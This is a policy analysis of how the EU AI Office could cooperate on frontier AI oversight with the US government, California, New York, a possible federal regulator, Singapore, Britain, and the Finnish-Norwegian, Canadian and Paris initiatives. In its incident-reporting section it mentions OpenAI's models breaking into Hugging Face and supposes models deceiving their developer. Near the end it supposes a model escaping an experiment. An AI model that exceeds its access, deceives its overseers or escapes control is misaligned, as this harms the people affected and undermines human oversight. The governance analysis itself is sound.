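A new "digital dialogue" between the Commission and the US government is the proposal most relevant to the AI Office's cases. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the AI Office, had argued for closer cooperation on regulation since her first visit to Washington in May 2025. In spring 2026 Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said both sides needed such a dialogue. According to Corlin's *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, Šefčovič added that Washington had little interest in reviving the TTC and preferred direct talks on particular issues to a formal structure.

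On 1 April 2026 the Commission confirmed that it was in talks about the dialogue, which it hoped would "clear up misunderstandings". Published descriptions of its subject differ. In June the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Virkkunen would be responsible for engaging Washington in a dialogue about the EU's digital proceedings against American companies (*EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026)). In early July an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the scope, level and frequency of the meetings. By then officials expected the agenda to include frontier AI models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. No formal first session is publicly known.

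The AI Office and the US centre would be obvious participants in a dialogue about frontier models and cybersecurity, which would deal partly with safety. A dialogue about proceedings would deal with enforcement and, given who is asking for it, trade. The AI Office's cases could come up in either, because Virkkunen is politically responsible for them and would also be talking to the US government.

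### Influence over cases, or fewer surprises?

The day after the Commission's announcement, 22 civil society organisations asked it to stop the dialogue. In EDRi's *No Privileged US Access To Europe's Tech Law Oversight* (2026), they argued that it would give a foreign government privileged influence over how the EU enforces its laws, including the AI Act. They said that companies under investigation can already put their case to the Commission, and that a second, secret channel through Washington would give American companies another way to weaken oversight, while the public has hardly any access. Table.Media's *Digital regulation* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament and business representatives had similar fears.

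This argument is strong in the case of AI. A developer's reply to the Commission's findings goes on the file, and a court can review it later. If the US government made the same case over dinner with a commissioner, there would be no record, and a European competitor or a victim of the model would not know about the conversation.

Supporters of the dialogue reply that the two governments will discuss these cases anyway, and that a regular forum lets each side explain its plans before the other hears about them from the press and assumes the worst. For example, if the Commission opened an investigation of an American developer a week before talks on steel, Washington might take it for a bargaining move. A short explanation of the legal grounds could prevent a hasty tariff. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a technology industry association, wants a broad dialogue that also covers cybersecurity, investment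 and supply chains.

However, surprise does not seem to have been the main cause of past retaliation. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024, so the US government had more than a year's notice of a possible fine. It imposed the visa bans anyway because it objected to the enforcement itself, and more explanation would probably not have changed that.

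The 1991 competition agreement shows that notice and consultation need not give the other side control. But under that agreement the Commission discusses the facts and law of a case with American competition enforcers. In the digital dialogue it would be talking to an administration that has offered tariff relief for softer enforcement, so the timing and content of the notice matter more. The Commission could tell the US government about an investigation when it tells the company, and explain the legal grounds, without sharing draft decisions or discussing the size of a fine. It could also publish a list of the meetings and keep the trade commissioner out of them. The US government would lose little that it is entitled to, and the AI Office could still discuss tests and incidents with the US centre.

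### Has the pressure worked?

American pressure on digital policy has worked elsewhere. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its planned tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days.

The record in the EU is more mixed. The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025, during the tariff dispute. In early September, it postponed a decision to fine Google over online advertising after Šefčovič reportedly objected, while Brussels was waiting for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. It imposed a fine of €2.95 billion less than a week later. This is the clearest case in which trade considerations seem to have affected the timing of enforcement.

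AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, and other organisations wrote in the *NGO Letter to von der Leyen on defending digital sovereignty* that the EU had accepted a one-sided trade deal and delayed urgent enforcement, and that this had "only encouraged the US administration to push for more". The steel tariffs are some evidence for this. By spring 2026 the EU had begun to talk more about cooperation and less about fines, as Corlin noted, but it had obtained no relief on steel.

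The most important possible concession on AI is the postponement of some AI Act duties. The Commission ruled out any pause in July 2025, but in November it proposed delaying the rules on high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026. The proposal would delay them by up to 16 months and set a later date for AI inside regulated products such as machinery. By June 2026 the EU had delayed key provisions after industry complained that they could impede innovation, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

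American pressure may have contributed. In November 2025 an EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been talking to the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act. But there are good European explanations too. More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

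The EU's choice of which duties to postpone also counts against the idea that Washington was the main cause of the delay. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which affect many European manufacturers, banks and employers, but not the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American developers, or the AI Office's powers to enforce those duties. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please Washington, it would probably have delayed these powers first.

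In late August the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules as a very large search engine, and the next day it sent questions to AI developers, according to Pixel Magazine. A few days later Virkkunen argued that American courts also end up policing technology companies, according to AFP's *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026).

This evidence covers only cases that the Commission opened. If officials decided not to open an investigation for fear of tariffs, or asked a developer for less than they needed, there might be no public trace. The distrust also affects work that has little to do with fines. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026), written after workshops on the transatlantic relationship, concluded that political rhetoric was hampering nominally apolitical cooperation even as the two sides moved closer on AI governance. Scott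 wrote that for many European officials the turning point was the American attempt to take over Greenland in early 2026, rather than any dispute about technology.

The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic will test EU enforcement more than the questions sent so far, because they can lead to fines. Opening them in January rather than December would not show that Washington had intervened, since officials are still assessing the companies' replies. An objection from the trade commissioner, as in the Google case, or a long delay after the AI Office had finished its work would be better evidence of intervention.

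## Other partners in the United States and abroad

The AI Office can work with other partners without waiting for the White House. Two US states have passed laws on the most capable models, several foreign governments test models themselves, and Congress may one day create a federal regulator.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law.

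All three laws use the number of calculations in a model's training as a rough measure of how powerful it is.

| | AI Act (models with systemic risk) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, whatever their revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
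| What the public sees | Summaries, where they help to reduce risk (code of practice) | A safety framework and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
| First incident report | 2 to 15 days (code of practice) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

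The state thresholds are ten times as high as the European one, but the leading American developers are well above all of them. The penalties differ far more. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe, while in California it would have to commit several hundred violations to owe that much. Article 92 of the AI Act lets officials demand access to a model and test it, which neither state law allows.

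The state laws are still useful to the AI Office, mainly because they make developers put their safety practices in writing. A large developer in California must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, and it breaks the law if it does not follow that framework. The AI Office can read these documents without asking anyone. If the developer of the power plant model said in its California framework that it tested every model against industrial control systems, but its confidential report to the AI Office mentioned no such test, European officials would know to ask about the discrepancy.

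SB 53 also applies to some models that the AI Act may not cover. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. These summaries could help with the kind of case the Commission and the developers' lawyers are now arguing about, but they are not public.

Incident reports would help less than the table suggests. California counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, so the company probably had no duty to tell California, unless its models had deceived it in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. An attack that wrecked one small power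 plant's controls might not qualify either, although it would be a serious incident under the AI Act.

### What a state may agree with the EU

Commissioner Virkkunen has pointed to the states as evidence that America already has AI rules. She counted hundreds of them and expected American courts to supply much of the rest, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). Stan also mentions Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general in August 2026, in which the company agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook. State officials acting together can change how a large technology company behaves. But most state AI laws have little to do with dangerous models, so Virkkunen's count is of little use in judging the AI Office's prospects of finding a partner.

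The Commission has had an office in San Francisco since 2022, and its first head met Californian legislators working on AI bills. There is no known public record of an agreement between the AI Office and either state.

The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires the consent of Congress for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Courts have applied this less strictly than the wording suggests, since a literal reading would rule out almost any arrangement. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued California over an agreement that linked its carbon market to Quebec's. A federal court ruled in California's favour the following year, and the government later dropped its appeal. California's privacy regulator has since signed declarations of cooperation with its French and British counterparts, which cover matters such as joint research and the exchange of good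 practice.

An agreement with the AI Office on definitions, test methods and general warnings would probably be safe on the same grounds. Sharing a developer's confidential reports would be riskier. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a Californian law on Holocaust-era insurance policies because it interfered with the president's foreign policy. The current administration opposes European technology rules as part of its foreign policy, and it could argue that a state interferes in the same way if it helps the EU fine an American company.

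SB 53 allows California to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign authorities. The AI Office could therefore receive the reports only if the law changed or the developer consented.

New York may be a better partner than California for confidential work. The amended RAISE Act places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, including the New York branches of foreign banks. The department is clearly a "regulatory authority", as Article 78 of the AI Act requires, whereas California's emergency office would have more difficulty showing that it is one. New York's financial supervisors also have experience working with foreign counterparts, though the new office has not yet supervised any AI developers.

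The federal government may still try to remove both laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court to block these laws or Congress to override them. This gives the AI Office a reason to start with work that would remain useful if a state lost its powers, such as a shared definition of an incident.

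### A federal regulator

Three proposals before Congress would give the AI Office its first American counterpart with legal power over developers. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Some of the regulators would be more useful partners than others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator could discuss tests and dangerous models with the AI Office but would have few rules to enforce alongside the European ones. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator would therefore have a file on the power plant model before any European saw the model, which would make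 the regulator an excellent source of early warnings. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where they would know more about a model's development than the AI Office could easily learn from documents.

Any of these regulators would probably satisfy the AI Act's condition about regulatory authorities. But Congress would also have to authorise the new regulator to give companies' secrets to foreign governments, as it did for the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission. Without that authorisation, even a regulator with strong domestic powers could be unable to send the EU a test report. The regulator would also belong to the department that leads the tariff talks with the EU, so European officials would have reason to ask how independently it could act.

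The politics have become somewhat more favourable. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Congress, but warned that it would take time. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and the president can veto any bill the new Congress passes. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in July 2027, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later, in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

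### The arrangement with Singapore

The AI Office already has a written agreement with one foreign testing body. In November 2024 the Commission's services and Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information signed an "administrative arrangement" for the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. According to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*, the two sides agreed to work on the safety of general-purpose models through:

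- exchanges of information and best practices;
- joint testing and evaluations;
- the development of tools and benchmarks;
- work on standards;
- research on how to make AI safe and trustworthy.

They would also exchange views on trends in the technology, and they left room to add other subjects later.

The list is short and general, but it goes further than what ministers agreed at Leuven seven months earlier. There, the EU and the United States named benchmarks as a topic for their scientists to discuss, whereas the EU and Singapore agreed to develop benchmarks and test models together. The EU-Singapore arrangement is also part of a wider Digital Partnership, signed in 2023, which gives the cooperation a formal framework beyond the two testing bodies. The US Dialogue's only such framework was the Trade and Technology Council, which *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race*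 (Blablová, Němečková et al., 2026) describes as no longer active.

An American version could copy most of this text, because it would need no power to compel developers and none of the five items depends on confidential information about a particular company. It could usefully add a named contact on each side and a date for the first joint test. The announcement of the Singapore arrangement includes neither, which may matter. Singapore and the AI Office both took part in the joint exercise of July 2025 but worked on different parts of it, and no test by the two of them alone is publicly known. The signed arrangement has so far produced little more visible joint work than the US Dialogue did.

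Singapore's main strength is its experience of testing in many languages, which is valuable to the AI Office because the EU has 24 official languages. Singapore has no special influence over American developers. The EU also has Digital Partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada, as Blablová and colleagues note, and could use them to make similar arrangements.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

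Britain has the most experienced government testers in Europe. *Looking ahead*, the Oxford brief of March 2025, uses its four levels of engagement to describe how the AI Office could work with them.

*Collaboration* means that staff from both bodies work on the same problem as one team. The brief recommends this where the subject is not sensitive and neither body can solve the problem alone, or where the problem is urgent. International standards are the main example. The two bodies could also pay for researchers to rotate between their offices, and they could test models together once the models are on sale.

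In *coordination*, each body does its own work but adapts it to the other's. They might agree who evaluates which models, measure results in the same way and meet regularly to interpret them. The brief suggests that Britain could lead on new test methods and the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office works on standard methods that fit its legal procedures. Britain's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could be particularly useful to the office. A memorandum of understanding on evaluations would be a starting point.

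*Communication* is a less demanding form of cooperation, in which each body shares what it has learned without expecting the other to change anything. The brief recommends this for incident reports and for monitoring new risks, where the two bodies have different mandates.

The fourth level is *separation*, for work that involves sensitive or proprietary information, would bring more drawbacks than benefits if shared, or reflects different political priorities. This includes pre-release model tests that concern national security.

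This division is sensible, but the most valuable information falls into the last category. Britain's institute often sees American models before release, and it has the same reason as the US centre to keep its findings from a body that can fine the models' developers. The brief mentions the AI Office's role as a regulator as a difference to keep in mind, but this role deserves more weight because it limits almost every proposal in the brief that involves a named model.

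The brief also lists mutual recognition of test results as a possible form of collaboration. That was ambitious in March 2025, when Britain had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none, so there were only British results to recognise. The AI Office could get most of the benefit of recognition by using British results to decide which models to test itself.

Britain has one clear advantage over the United States as a partner because nobody has told its institute to resist European regulation. It is also willing to sign cooperation agreements. On 12 November 2026, Britain and Norway signed a statement of intent under which AI Norway, a hub within the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, will seek closer cooperation with the British institute on testing models and assessing their risks. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the statement is not binding and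 that the two governments want to follow it with a memorandum of understanding. The Oxford brief proposed a similar memorandum between Britain and the AI Office 20 months before the Norwegian statement, but none is publicly known.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its 22 signatories at launch included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia and Singapore, and von der Leyen for the Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

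The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

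Because von der Leyen signed, the second request is the most relevant one for the AI Office, which already receives reports of serious incidents. The signatories could start sharing warnings with each other without waiting for a new institution. But very few of them have a leading developer on their territory, so the AI Office would probably give more information than it received. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reported that the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI at the same UN gathering.

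### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada has proposed a more specific institution. In mid-September Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke in favour of a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board. Within days, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G20 and then G7 counterparts. Solomon said the new body would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

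The comparison with the Financial Stability Board does not quite fit, because that board does not inspect banks or approve their products, which it leaves to national authorities. The G20 set it up in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney later chaired it. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, watches for dangers to the financial system and recommends standards, which are not legally binding. A board that tested each new AI model itself would be a much bigger undertaking, because it would need laboratories, secure computers and access to unreleased models.

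A board modeled more closely on the Financial Stability Board (FSB) might be more achievable and would suit the AI Office better. The FSB publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system, and national regulators then require those banks to hold more capital. A technology board could similarly list the models that need the closest attention and leave each authority to apply its own law. The AI Office could use the list to choose which models to evaluate, and an American member could agree to it without accepting European rules.

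The financial board works largely because the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury belong to it. Nobody has announced that Washington would join Canada's version. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* that on 3 December Solomon was still urging other governments to set something up very quickly. In Europe, support is growing outside government. Uuk reports that the three civil society groups that want the EU to verify developers' claims also ask EU leaders to back Canada's version.

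### The Paris Call

Leading American developers signed the Paris Call, unlike the other two plans. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, but no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI. The European Commission is on neither list.

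The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, building on the work of the International Network. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test tools and results. The repository would be similar to the online hub that the EU and the United States planned in 2022, and would be particularly welcome now that the US centre has stopped publishing its reports.

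The commitments are weaker where they would require more of developers. Companies will support evaluation by independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a developer could argue that it already does enough. On incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of aligning their definitions and sharing timely information, and will explore whether a mechanism for this would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

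The criticism is fair if the declaration is the only means of holding companies to their promises. But the AI Office has its own enforcement powers, and a public promise can be useful to it. If OpenAI or Anthropic resisted a request for access by independent evaluators, European officials could ask why the company had endorsed such access in Paris. They could not make the same argument against Google or Meta, which did not sign. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign either.

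### What only the United States can supply

The 2024 Dialogue was meant to let scientists exchange information about benchmarks, risks and trends. Other partners could now supply much of that information. Britain could contribute its methods and Singapore its experience with languages. The Paris repository could also make results easier to compare, if the signatories build it.

The leading AI developers are in the United States, so the AI Office cannot get everything it needs from other partners. Only the US government can promise not to block European testers with another export control letter. Britain, the most trusted foreign tester, saw in September how quickly access to a new model can disappear. Blablová and colleagues therefore call the United States both Europe's main partner in AI and its largest potential strategic vulnerability.

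Federal agencies also hold classified knowledge about attacks and weapons, and they have used it to test models that no European authority has seen. California may learn something about models that companies use only internally, but it has no comparable testers. Only an American authority can send officials into a laboratory in San Francisco to stop an experiment that has no connection with the EU market. If a model escaped from such an experiment, the AI Office could act only once the effects reached Europe.

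At the G7 summit in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada supported the idea, but the leaders made no binding agreement. Such a coalition could give the EU access that the Paris Call and the Finnish-Norwegian call cannot. It would also let Washington shape the rules for other countries, and the EU would have to decide how much of its own law to discuss in return for access.
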